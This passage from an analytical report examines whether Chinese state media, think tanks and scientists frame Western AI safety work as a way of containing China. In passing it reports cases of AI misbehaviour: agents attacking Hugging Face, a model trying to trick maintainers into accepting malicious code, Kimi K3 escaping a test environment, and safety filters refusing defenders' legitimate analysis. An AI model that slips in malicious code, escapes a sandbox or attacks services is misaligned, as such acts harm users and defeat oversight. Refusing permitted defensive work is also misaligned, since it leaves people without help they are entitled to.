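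However, the agreement is only about the risk. *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作* (郑, 2026), an article on American and Chinese cooperation in the state-owned financial outlet Yicai, describes the framework as giving development and safety equal importance. The framework grades risks by how people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread, and leaves room for trial and error in low-risk uses. The first two editions were guidance without the force of law. A Chinese official could endorse the whole framework and still reject a slowdown.

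### Does the accusation depend on the trigger?

Amodei's essay asked for curbs on China, so it is a poor test of how state media treat AI safety in general. When safety news has nothing to do with China, state media should still make the containment accusation if they see all Western safety work that way, but should mostly not make it if they are reacting to the curbs. The most useful comparisons are between one newspaper's, or one person's, responses to safety news that involves curbs on China and safety news that doesn't.

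Science and Technology Daily, which the Ministry of Science and Technology publishes, is one such case. In May 2026 Anthropic issued a policy paper with two scenarios for 2028, in one of which the United States keeps a lead of 12 to 24 months and dominates the rules for AI. The paper urged Washington to take tougher measures to slow China down. Liang and Hu (2026), in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*, criticised it on the newspaper's English page. (China Daily gave the same diagnosis in the headline of an opinion article in July, China Daily's *Closed-model protection call due to anxiety of competition* (2026).)

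Three months later the same newspaper reported on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Two American safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had just published their investigation of the attack. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* translates parts of the newspaper's report and finds its language strong but neutral and technical. The newspaper wrote that AI safety research could no longer avoid the question of how to stop groups of agents from amplifying risk together. It relied on American safety researchers for much of its report and treated them as a source of facts. The two articles are not perfectly comparable because the May article was in English and the August report was in Chinese.

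In the second case, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told Global Times in September that Amodei wanted to protect his company's competitive advantage. A month earlier, she had spoken to Guangming Daily, a party newspaper for educated readers, about safety tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute had run 122 tests on models from Anthropic and OpenAI and found unauthorised behaviour in ten of them, with 19 violations in all. In the worst one, a model tried to trick the maintainers of a software project into accepting malicious code.

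In *当AI开始“越界”，国际社会如何扎紧安全藩篱*, 曹 (2026) reported these findings as evidence of a real danger of losing control, and argued that governments could no longer rely on companies to regulate themselves and repair the damage afterwards. Xiao spoke there about balancing innovation with governance and safety with development. She repeated the familiar line that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity, but the discussion was about how to govern AI, not about American intentions.

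In the August party newspaper article, 曹 showed how serious the danger was by citing a forecast by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, that there was a 60% chance of AI systems creating their own successors without human help by the end of 2028. The article did include some suspicion of the companies, again over money. It quoted a computer scientist at Imperial College London who said that OpenAI's warnings about its model's hacking abilities were also an advertisement for the model.

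Other state outlets presented the Hugging Face incident as a Chinese success. American models had refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because their safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Xinhua, the state news agency, wrote that GLM-5.2 had "saved the day". On the microblogging site Weibo, state-led accounts promoted hashtags about OpenAI losing control of its model and Hugging Face turning to a Chinese one. ChinaTalk doubts that Beijing necessarily ordered this, since patriotic stories attract readers anyway. It adds that Hugging Face seems to have used GLM-5.2 mainly to investigate the attack afterwards.

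Chen and colleagues used the incident to argue against American restrictions on Chinese models, which the American government was reportedly considering banning that week. One of their experts said the incident exposed the flaws of America's closed approach and the irony of its "national security guardrails". Chen and colleagues complained about containment, but they believed the attack was real and wanted more cooperation on safety.

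Before Amodei's essay appeared, Yuyuan Tantian, an influential social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, had already warned that the planned AI safety talks with Washington could become another attempt to contain China, according to a column in Jewish World Review. This suggests that the prospect of talks, and not only curbs, can prompt the accusation, at least from one account.

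Accusations of a new Cold War also follow events that have little to do with safety. In February 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that growth in AI should take precedence over safety concerns. China Daily responded that his government was turning AI into a battlefield in a new Cold War. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two advanced models on national security grounds. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, compared this to Cold War tactics, while Science and Technology Daily's *Who Is Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?* (2026) blamed a desire to preserve American supremacy. Searching for "Cold War" is therefore a poor way to find commentary that describes AI safety as a means of containing China, because state media also use the phrase when American officials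 play down safety.

The best test would be state media's reaction to "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help slow the industry down. The request is close to what Amodei proposed two months later, but without his chip curbs. In *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, Hajdari (2026) describes Beijing at the time as showing no wish to slow down and as busy launching its own international AI organisation with 29 founding members, but quotes no Chinese reaction to the letter. This is not evidence that state media ignored it. A researcher would have to search the Chinese archives of People's Daily, Xinhua and Global Times for the days that followed to establish that.

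The same search is necessary for the Bletchley summit and for the International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific assessment of AI risks. China's signature at Bletchley shows what its diplomats accepted, but not how its newspapers covered the summit. Until that search is done, it would be wrong to count either as silence or approval.

Even the comparisons that favour the trigger explanation are flawed, because the safety news that state media took seriously was about American models behaving badly, and a Chinese newspaper loses nothing by believing such stories. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of an isolated test environment at the same British institute, according to HotNews.ro. Coverage of that escape is a more demanding test. If state media reported it as soberly as they reported OpenAI's, their interest in safety would look much less like a wish to see American companies embarrassed.

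The evidence so far suggests that curbs on China make the accusation more likely but are not the only thing that prompts it. It cannot show how much more likely, because it consists of a handful of articles from different newspapers. Some are in English and others in Chinese, and the language may itself make a difference.

### How much authority each source has

People who study Chinese official language usually rank texts by how senior their authors are and how many officials must approve them. The harshest accusations in September came from texts near the bottom of that ranking.

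Xi's speeches and the party's formal decisions carry the most authority, because everyone in the system has to follow them. MIRI quotes Xi as telling the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", and as calling for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. This commits the leadership to treating loss of control as a real problem, but it does not commit China to any particular agreement with the United States.

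The ministries rank below them. A written statement, such as the Commerce Ministry's 9 September rejection of the distillation charges, sets out a position that other officials will then repeat. A spokesman's answer also represents the government, but only on the question asked, and it may be deliberately uninformative. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that when a reporter asked on 7 May about plans for AI talks with Washington, the ministry said there was "no information available at this time". The two governments held such talks in September.

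A minister's signed article, like Chen's, is a good guide to what his ministry wants other officials to worry about. It does not set policy for diplomats or AI regulators, who have their own priorities.

People's Daily publishes some commentaries under pen names that regular readers recognise. One of these, Zhong Sheng, sounds like the Chinese for "voice of China" and signals an authoritative comment on foreign affairs. Such a commentary commits the party to an argument but not to any action. A Zhong Sheng article accusing Amodei of using safety to contain China would be far better evidence of the leadership's opinion than anything in Global Times.

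Reprints and expert interviews on the website People's Daily Online are easily mistaken for the newspaper's own commentary, which carries more authority. On 14 September, the website reprinted the news report with the three experts and credited it to Global Times. The editors evidently had no objection to the article, but reprinting it did not make it the opinion of People's Daily. In interviews with the website, some experts called American claims about Chinese AI "old wine in a new bottle", according to East View Press' *AI for good major countries should shoulder their responsibility*. The phrase was the experts' own and referred to accusations about trade and data, not to proposals for safety.

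Editorials in China Daily and Global Times carry less authority than official statements. They stay within limits that the party sets, and the party can let one stand as a warning or ignore it. An editorial's use of the phrase "Cold War playbook" does not bind the leadership, which could sign an AI agreement the next week without retracting anything. Yet the headline of Stan's article attributed the Cold War accusation to "Beijing", which makes a tabloid editorial sound like a state decision.

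The framework's political weight is hard to judge. The technical committee that drafted it has little political standing, but the CAC supervised the drafting, and three editions in just over two years show a persistence that a single editorial cannot.

In September, the lower-ranking sources alleged a dishonest motive and the Foreign Ministry did not. The ministry's restraint shows that the government did not want to make the containment reading its official position that week. Guo and his superiors may still have believed the accusation privately, since diplomats are careful about alleging bad faith when they are about to meet the other side, and they can leave that to the newspapers.

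### Bargaining before the summit

Trump and Xi were due to meet on 24 September. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, was to see the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, the weekend before to prepare. The attacks on Amodei appeared just as both governments were deciding what to ask for, and may have been partly a negotiating tactic.

Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the July conference in Shanghai, identifies export controls and blacklistings as China's chief grievance, ahead of tariffs. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to the 2024 Geneva talks to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. Carnegie uses the term "chips for safety" for a trade of looser controls for safety commitments, and says Washington rejected such a trade in 2024.

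The containment reading is a convenient argument for a government seeking such an exchange. If American safety proposals look like a trick, the natural way for Washington to prove they are sincere is to relax the chip controls. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, giving Beijing's perspective to the Associated Press, asked what cooperation on safety would even look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power. This position is close to conditional distrust, and a negotiator can hold it without believing any of the Global Times editorial.

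China also had a commercial reason to resist limits on open-weight models, because several of its leading companies publish their model weights and would be heavily affected. Lianhe Zaobao's *专家警告AI或干扰核指挥 促美中建立防范机制* quotes Bessent as saying that he wanted the talks to cover these models as well as closed ones. Chinese officials had already told the world that Americans use safety to hold China back, so they would find it easier to present such limits as another example.

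China Daily's editorial fits this account well. It attacked the American executives, left the American government room to negotiate and ended by recommending the talks. But an editor who sincerely distrusted the executives could have written the same text without instructions from a negotiator. ChinaTalk argues that political analysts in Beijing find it hard to believe that Americans like Amodei mean what they say, and so look for commercial or political reasons.

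The timing is inconclusive. Liang and Hu published their attack on Anthropic in late May, about two weeks after an earlier summit in Beijing, when the two leaders had no imminent meeting to prepare for. But the two governments were discussing trade or technology for much of 2026, so almost any article that year came shortly before or after some negotiation.

State media coverage from after the September summit would be better evidence. If the accusation was mostly a tactic, it should have become rarer once the presidents had agreed on a dialogue, at least until the first meeting approached. A state news portal published one early item, *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (卢, 2026), on 5 October. The headline is a question about whether the United States and China have reached a "turning point" on AI. That is milder than "Cold War playbook", but an article with a question as its headline could express almost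 any opinion.

Amodei's second essay allows a cleaner comparison because it came out in November, after the September summit, and he kept to his position on China in it. A researcher could compare how Global Times and China Daily responded to it with what they published in September. If the November editorials were equally harsh, that would suggest the newspapers mean what they say about him, or at least that they were not saying it only to help the negotiators in September.

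## Analysts at think tanks and universities

Global Times quoted experts to support its criticism of Amodei. On 16 September 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reported that, in the opinion of Chinese experts, Americans who want to slow AI down and Americans who reject any moratorium share the purpose of containing China's AI and preserving American technological hegemony. Nothing Washington did about the pace of AI could disprove this claim about motive, because speeding up and slowing down would both confirm it.

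Reporters choose which experts to call and which of their comments to print, so articles like this are poor evidence of what experts in general think. Two days earlier, another reporter at the same newspaper, Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, cited an expert who said that no winner of an AI race could escape the risks and that cooperation was the only way forward. Work that analysts publish under their own names is a better guide, and most of it is closer to the view of Chen's expert than to that of Qi's.

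### CICIR and CASS

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) is tied to the Ministry of State Security, so it is the institute where one would most expect to find the view that Western AI safety is a means of containing China. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety with Chinese and foreign experts, has summarised two recent CICIR texts in English, and neither summary includes that view.

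In late 2025 Li Yan, who directs CICIR's institute for technology and cyber security, gave an interview about technological competition with the United States. According to Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, she said Washington saw China's rise as a "tech war" and was repeating its past containment of the Soviet Union and Japan. She also accused the American military of planning for "cognitive warfare" since 2015 and said that AI models with an ideological slant now extended the reach of such operations. Yet she also named two global dangers, which were the loss of control over self-learning AI systems and the risk that uncertainty about technology would lead great powers to misjudge each other and drift into a confrontation they could not stop.

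Li accused the United States of containment through its technology policy, but did not say that American warnings about AI were part of it. She criticised Washington for deregulating AI at home, and said it was practising technology diplomacy with a small group of allies and excluding everyone else. That last claim was about technology in general, not safety rules, so only a loose coder would count it as a claim that safety rules are used to exclude.

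CICIR published the other text, an essay on China-US relations, on 13 May 2026, the day Trump's visit to Beijing began. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, AI Safety in China's survey of expert reactions to the visit, the essay warned that a loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises. The essay also argued that only China and the United States had the resources and influence to lead the world towards effective rules.

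They cited the International AI Safety Report, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as evidence of rapid progress in AI, and Anthropic's Mythos model as an example of the danger. Analysts who believed that the West had invented the risk to hold China back would be unlikely to choose this evidence. The date may explain the friendly tone, though, because an institute so close to a ministry has good reason to avoid offending the president's guest.

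Two summaries show that people at CICIR can both distrust American policy and fear runaway AI, but they don't show how many of their colleagues agree. Summaries also leave out the original wording, which matters because Chinese critics often accuse Washington of 泛安全化 (*fan anquanhua*), or treating everything as a security matter, which is a milder charge than containment (*ezhi*).

The most relevant writing at CASS is by Zhou Hui of its Institute of Law, who led one of the two groups of scholars that drafted model AI laws for China. In an essay from late 2025, he cited leading scientists' warnings that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals could threaten human survival. AI Safety in China reports that he wanted the State Council to have legal power to suspend the development or use of such systems, under strict conditions to prevent abuse.

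Zhou was thus asking his own government to prepare for the kind of halt that some Chinese writers find suspicious when an American company proposes it. He saw competition with other countries as a reason to regulate sooner, because early regulation would give China more influence over global rules. He admitted that Chinese legal scholars disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

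He also co-wrote an article in *Science* with other legal scholars and with staff of Alibaba and DeepSeek. They recommended "a more cautious approach" to the most advanced models, because people might misuse open-source ones to cause extreme harm. They also called for international cooperation on such risks. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai, who studies international politics at CASS, called for official AI talks with Washington to resume.

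None of this expresses suspicion of Western AI safety. But it comes from two people at a very large academy. The one whose reasoning is better documented specializes in domestic law and so has little occasion to discuss American motives.

### Fu Ying, Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao at Tsinghua

Fu Ying, the former vice-minister, is more critical of the United States than the CASS authors. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, written after an AI summit in Paris, Fu (2025) complained of "consistent US efforts to block China’s technological progress" and said they were poisoning the atmosphere for cooperation. She wrote that Chinese concern about AI safety was mostly about two kinds of risk, those from present applications and those from more advanced AI in the future, and proposed geopolitical interference as a third.

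Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, also put American technology policy on his list of AI risks. Fu included it for a different reason. She thought AI would be safest if American innovation and Chinese manufacturing were combined, and that politics was preventing this. She recalled telling Henry Kissinger in 2019 that people should be able to keep AI under control if the two countries cooperated, but that machines were "more likely to gain the upper hand" if countries used advanced AI against each other.

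Her position is close to conditional distrust, and she does not accuse Western scientists of bad faith. In Paris she disagreed with Bengio about open-source AI. He worried that criminals and other bad actors would misuse it, while she thought openness helped people find and fix weaknesses sooner. She still called a passage in his report "particularly thought-provoking". But courtesy to foreign scientists may be part of her job. Singer and colleagues found that the Chinese safety association in which she is a leading figure exists mainly to represent China in international discussions.

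Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Fu's centre, wrote at least three articles on AI and the United States in the four months before Amodei's essay. In one, from 12 May 2026, she called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and recommended narrower projects, such as exchanges on how to evaluate models and joint exercises for AI emergencies. A day later, in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao (2026) wrote that, in her experience of unofficial talks, many Chinese and American experts had similar fears about advanced AI, whatever their politics.

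In the same article, Xiao asked Washington not to view every aspect of AI governance through "the framework of technological containment". She was asking Americans to keep safety separate from containment, which makes sense only if she thought the two were separable. A search for the word "containment" might wrongly count her sentence as an example of the view that AI safety is a means of containment.

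By September, Xiao had more complaints about the American government. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), she pointed out that it wanted to discuss shared risks while treating China's most advanced AI as a threat and adding sanctions. But she also criticized China. Among the acts of mutual distrust that could wreck the dialogue, she listed a Chinese vulnerability database's announcement of a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude and Alibaba's subsequent ban on using Claude internally. She also wrote that Americans had proposed much of the agenda because Beijing had not publicly explained what it wanted from the talks, whereas a writer inclined to the exclusion claim would have blamed Washington.

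Xiao asked the governments to avoid new technology restrictions immediately before a meeting, but she did not demand an end to existing ones before talks could begin. She also suggested that each country name an agency for the other to call in an AI emergency. Her remark to Global Times about Amodei's commercial motive, published eleven days later, does not contradict these proposals. The two texts also had different audiences, and Chinese scholars may write more gently for foreigners.

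Sun Chenghao, another scholar at the centre, has gone further and defended Anthropic's safety rules. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted the company to drop contract terms that forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. Sun says in Fudan University's *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic* that punishing firms for keeping safety guardrails encourages the industry to put contracts before constraints, and pushes the risks onto the battlefield and society. He evidently regards the guardrails as real safeguards, though a Chinese scholar could easily say so in this case because it meant siding with an American company against the American government.

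### Fudan on Anthropic's proposal for a pause

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai saw the same guardrails as part of Anthropic's marketing. They were responding to *When AI Builds Itself*, a report of 4 June 2026 in which Anthropic warned that AI systems might soon design and train their own successors. The company proposed that leading laboratories find a way to slow or pause development. It said that a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less, so laboratories in several countries, including China, would have to stop together and verify that the others had stopped.

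In *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), published on 17 June, Yao Xu and four colleagues at Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance mainly suspected a commercial motive. Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public three days before it released the report calling for a pause, and a week before that had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Five days after proposing the pause, it released two new models. The researchers argued that a reputation for safety increases the company's value, and that its evidence of danger could also impress investors. For example, Anthropic said that Claude now wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, which would alarm people who fear self-improving AI but also make the company's shares more attractive.

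The researchers also criticized Amodei for not signing a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, that asked all laboratories to pause their largest projects for six months. This is a weak argument, since someone may reasonably reject a pause in 2023 and want one three years later, when AI is far more capable. But it shows that the Fudan researchers do not regard every Western call for a pause as a trick, since they fault Amodei for not supporting this one.

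Their points about national security are stronger, because they give Chinese readers reason to worry even if AI safety is not a pretext. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance protects Americans but not foreigners. The researchers also cite a Financial Times report that the company sent six engineers to the National Security Agency, America's electronic intelligence service, to help it use Mythos and design offensive cyber operations.

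Only one passage comes near the containment reading. Yao and colleagues write that corporate proposals for a pause "risk being utilized as instruments of geopolitical competition", but they do not say that Anthropic intends this or name China as the target. They argue that a pause would make it harder for new companies to enter the market and would prolong Anthropic's advantage, not that it would contain China. They draw much of their criticism from Americans, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, who called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing".

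The Fudan authors are noncommittal about the danger itself. They report the objections of two well-known sceptics, Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, and write that Jack Clark's forecast about self-improving AI, which Guangming Daily took seriously two months later, lacked published evidence. They seem more confident that a pause would fail, because companies can train models secretly in private data centres, the technology would change several times before diplomats finished negotiating, and thousands of start-ups and university laboratories would remain outside any agreement.

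The same centre later analysed a policy essay by Amodei, and Fudan University again described the analysis as being about the gap between technology companies' safety claims and "their concrete interests". Both analyses cast suspicion on a company.

### What experts said in public and in private in May 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart official talks on AI. Concordia's survey of Chinese reactions covers CICIR's essay and the views of Xiao, Sun and Cai Cuihong, the deputy director of the Fudan centre. All date from 11 to 14 May. Concordia chose the texts and called the experts cautiously optimistic.

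Sun wanted to build on the two countries' agreement that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. He proposed bringing in Britain, France and Russia, and turning the principle into detailed procedures for assessing and controlling risk. He thought a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic, so he wanted the two countries to agree on what AI must never do in those systems. He also suggested that they jointly assess the danger of losing control over AI agents.

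Cai was more guarded. She supported exchanges on incident reporting and model testing, but said China would not accept "being folded passively into" risk-assessment or compliance systems that the United States alone had defined. She wrote that global AI governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers, and that security must not become "an all-purpose justification" for restricting open-source models, scientific exchange or the movement of researchers.

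Cai's text barely qualifies for the broad count as an exclusion claim, because she described what China would refuse and didn't say that it had already happened. Her remark about justifications is the closest any of the four texts comes to a motive claim, but she was warning that somebody might use safety as a pretext in future. She still listed the loss of control over autonomous systems among the risks on which the countries should cooperate.

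A few days before the summit, the newsletter Geopolitechs published a less cordial account. Its author has attended some Track II dialogues, meetings where Chinese and American experts discuss AI without representing their governments. ChinaTalk reports that Concordia counts twelve such dialogues between China and the West.

According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese observers see a pattern in American history: the United States seeks negotiations and guardrails to constrain its rivals when its technological lead is small, and relies on pressure and restrictions when its lead is overwhelming. On this view, Washington tries to stop others from acquiring a strategic technology it already has, or at least to slow them down. Someone who applies this view to the AI talks is making a claim about American motives, but can still believe that the danger is real.

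The article partly supports the theory. It cites estimates that Chinese models were about seven or eight months behind American ones, so the lead was small when Washington became interested in talking. It also explains why American officials might want China to slow down for competitive reasons. If they required American companies to submit models for review before release, Chinese companies would catch up unless they faced the same requirement.

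However, the timing does not fit the theory very well. DeepSeek's R1 model had shown in January 2025 how small the American lead was, yet by the newsletter's own account the Trump administration showed little interest in safety talks for more than a year. Its attitude changed in April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos. Fear of models that are good at hacking explains the change at least as well. The Biden administration also held the Geneva talks while restricting chip sales, so the United States can negotiate and apply pressure at the same time.

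Other Chinese participants made a double-standard claim, arguing that a country truly worried about advanced AI would regulate its own companies before racing ahead. They thought China already had a fairly complete system of AI rules and asked why the United States, which had no federal AI law, should lead the conversation. The Americans replied that California had passed a law on advanced AI and that federal rules on consumer protection and cyber security already applied. They also said a catastrophe that began in the United States would soon reach China.

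Some Chinese experts feared that joint testing would let Americans gather intelligence on Chinese companies and perhaps on industrial or government data. The fear is greatest for "white-box" tests, in which examiners see a model's weights, code or training data, and Geopolitechs expects China to treat these as crossing a red line. "Black-box" tests, in which examiners see only a model's answers, reveal less but make it harder to check whether a country is keeping its promises. American companies would presumably be just as unwilling to open their models to Chinese inspectors. This worry is about how tests are designed, and the two countries could reduce it by exchanging methods and each testing its own models.

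Many Chinese observers also doubted that American promises would last, because Congress or a later administration could undermine an agreement even if the president sincerely wanted it. Some analysts worried that China might make real concessions and that a future US administration would then use the same arrangements as proof that China was "non-transparent" or "non-compliant". This concern fits none of the five claims, since it would remain even if the American negotiators were entirely honest.

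Some analysts also objected on diplomatic grounds that a two-country deal made too quickly would weaken China's claim to speak for developing countries and undercut its preference for working through the United Nations.

Geopolitechs does not name these people or say how many there were. It attributes the theory about guardrails to "some" observers, but says "many" policy analysts find it hard to trust American safety proposals while Washington treats China as a rival and tightens chip controls. This wording is slight evidence that such conditional distrust may be more common in these circles than the claim about motive, and it comes from one article by one participant.

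The contrast with Concordia's survey could mean that analysts are blunter in private, or that the two sources describe different people. Named scholars writing in the week of a summit have a strong incentive to be polite. Geopolitechs, however, found most participants fairly objective about each other's countries and willing to acknowledge what the other side did well.

### The AI scientists

Chinese scientists have written a lot about losing control of AI. In Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Karson Elmgren reviewed the public statements of Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo. In the statements included in the article, no scientist accuses the West of using safety to hold China back.

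Huang, a professor at Peking University, has more reason than most to resent American policy, because he chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is on the Entity List. He has written about machines that surpass the human brain since 2015, and he co-wrote the 2021 paper on their risks with Gao Wen. In 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's letter. In mid-2025, after his academy was listed, he still spoke well of the letter and claimed it was the reason OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5, which Elmgren finds implausible.

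In the same interview, Huang said people should respond to AI's risks by speeding up work on defences instead of slowing AI down. He compared this to building stronger shields instead of blunting a spear because it is too sharp. A researcher classifying his views from this remark alone might count him as an opponent of Western safety proposals, though he had signed one of the most famous of them.

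Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and spent more than a decade at IBM in the United States. He is known for the "AI-45° Law", the principle that safety and capability should improve at the same rate, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. Elmgren notes that Zhou introduced it soon after METR published a similar graph, and may have borrowed the idea. Zhou has also put resources into the principle. His laboratory does much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities.

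Zhang Bo, of Tsinghua, is one of the founders of AI research in China. He said in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines approached human intelligence, but had already lost control of rudimentary ones. He meant that neural networks were unreliable and hard to explain. He has since warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops a consciousness of its own, and called for international standards. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products. Elmgren notes that this gives him a reason to emphasise the danger. Chinese newspapers make the same charge against Amodei.

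Chinese scientists rarely contradict the party in public, and some may talk about AI safety to appear far-sighted. But Elmgren thinks they have considerable freedom where the leadership has not settled its position. Most of the statements were in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, and many were speeches to audiences in China, so they were probably not meant to reassure foreigners.

These three men are not a representative sample of Chinese AI scientists. Elmgren chose them partly because they were among the most vocal on safety, so a scientist who regarded it as an American trick would not have been included. The article is also about their views on AI, and they might have said something different if asked about the United States.

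### Are security analysts more suspicious than scientists?

The table covers the twelve articles and interviews by think tank and university authors that are discussed in most detail above. It leaves out conference remarks, quotations in the news and the anonymous participants in Geopolitechs.

| Institution | Texts | Claims about Western AI safety | Texts that mention loss of control as a risk | Narrow count | Broad count |
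|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICIR | 2 | None | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| CASS | 2 | None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tsinghua | 6 | Conditional distrust in one | At least 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Fudan | 2 | Exclusion in one, a profit motive in the other | 2, one of them without endorsing it | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | | At least 9 | 0 | 1 |

This result does not show that the motive claim is absent from Chinese think tanks. Even in a random sample, finding none in twelve texts would be compatible with a true share of up to about 26%. This sample is not random, since half the texts come from one centre at Tsinghua and Xiao alone wrote three.

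The foreign-policy scholars express more suspicion of the United States than the three scientists do, partly because of their subjects. They write about sanctions, summits and who makes the rules, so they have more reason to discuss American intentions than a scientist writing about whether a model will deceive its testers.

Specialists in international relations can sound much like scientists when they write about a technical risk. Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, published a long essay on how AI could help terrorists obtain dangerous biological materials. According to AI Safety in China, her main concern was the lack of binding rules, though she also said that great-power rivalry was weakening trust and that developing countries struggled to get access to important safety databases. CICIR's essay also treats the danger as real and does not discuss American motives.

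Scientists can sound like diplomats when they write about institutions. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University led a 2025 report for China's World Internet Conference. The report said that only a small group of countries took part in cross-border safety tests of advanced models, and it favoured a broader system under the United Nations. This comes close to claiming that China is excluded, but the report does not say that anyone had shut China out, and one of its two leaders works in Britain.

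Disagreement about which risks are urgent can also look like suspicion. In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, ranked AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It considered a loss of control extremely severe but unlikely in the near term, and gave that risk medium-to-low priority. It was far more worried about coding models that could help hackers, and rated eleven of the fifteen Chinese models it tested as medium or high risk.

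Chan offers a reason for such rankings in *China is scared of AI*. Chinese companies have less computing power, so they think AI is still far from rapidly improving itself, and policymakers seem to agree. After the Geneva talks in 2024, Geopolitechs reported that most Chinese experts were more concerned about China's right to develop AI than about the catastrophic risks that worried the Americans. An expert with those priorities may reject a slowdown without having a view on why Americans want one.

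Scientists and governance researchers are most fairly compared by their responses to the same kind of proposal. Huang, a scientist, signed a Western call for a pause in 2023, while Yao and colleagues at Fudan, who study AI governance, were suspicious of another in 2026. But the 2023 call came from a non-profit and the 2026 one from a company that was about to sell shares, and Yao and colleagues used the non-profit's letter as evidence against the company. Their suspicion seems to have depended more on who was asking for the pause than on their profession. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on one scientist and one article.

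## Technology media and online discussion

Two studies suggest that Chinese technology media usually summarise Western warnings about AI without questioning the motives behind them. However, both also found that Chinese writers and editors often cut the passages about China, which are the most likely to make readers suspicious. Readers' comments can be much more hostile than the articles, but there is much less evidence about them.

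### The first Chinese reactions to "AI 2027"

"AI 2027" is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published on 3 April 2025. In it, two fictional companies, the American OpenBrain and the Chinese DeepCent, race to build superhuman AI. Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's model, and the rivalry pushes both countries to cut corners on safety. In one of the two endings, AI wipes out humanity. A Chinese reader could take the scenario as a warning about AI, an attack on China, or both.

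*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers the first few days of Chinese reactions. It analyses nine items from a search of news sites, video platforms, forums, microblogs and personal blogs. The search concentrated on 4 to 7 April and used an AI research tool to find additional sites.

| Item | Platform | Views | What it kept about China |
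|---|---|---|---|
| Article by AI Era | WeChat, Sina Finance, The Paper | Unknown | Nothing |
| Discussion thread | Zhihu | 155,480 | Long arguments about bias, chips and the race |
| Video summary | Bilibili | 105 | Most of the early plot |
| Podcast excerpt | Bilibili | 844 | Nothing |
| Post by an account affiliated with Peking University | Weibo | Not given | A brief mention of the race |
| Liu Wei's analysis | Personal blog | Not given | The race, the theft and a Chinese AI that betrays its makers |
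| "A Science Fiction Article" | Juejin | 24 | The race, the theft and Taiwan |
| Liu Pangpang's column | Tencent News | Not given | One joke |
| Short summary | Yumiok, a small blog | Not given | Nothing |

Five of the nine items discussed the race between the two countries at least briefly. Apart from the Zhihu thread, though, the items with known view counts had hardly any readers.

AI Era (新智元), a WeChat account about AI with millions of followers, published its article within a day of the original. Sina Finance, a large financial portal, and The Paper, a state-owned news site in Shanghai, then carried it. The article's timeline begins in late 2025 with the world's most expensive AI and ends in December 2027, when humans have only a few months left to control their own future. In the original scenario, China starts to take the race seriously in mid-2026. AI Era left out the mid-2026 entry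 and every other reference to China.

The article ended by criticizing the forecast. It cited experts who found the scenario unscientific or unrealistic, and it called some of the forecasters' opinions extreme. These criticisms did not present Western AI safety as a means of containing China.

Three well-known outlets did not mention China in their coverage of the scenario, but this probably reflects one decision rather than a policy, because AI Era published first and the other two, both news sites, carried the same article. Smaller writers seem to have copied it too, since several described the 71-page scenario as 76 pages long, the figure in AI Era's headline.

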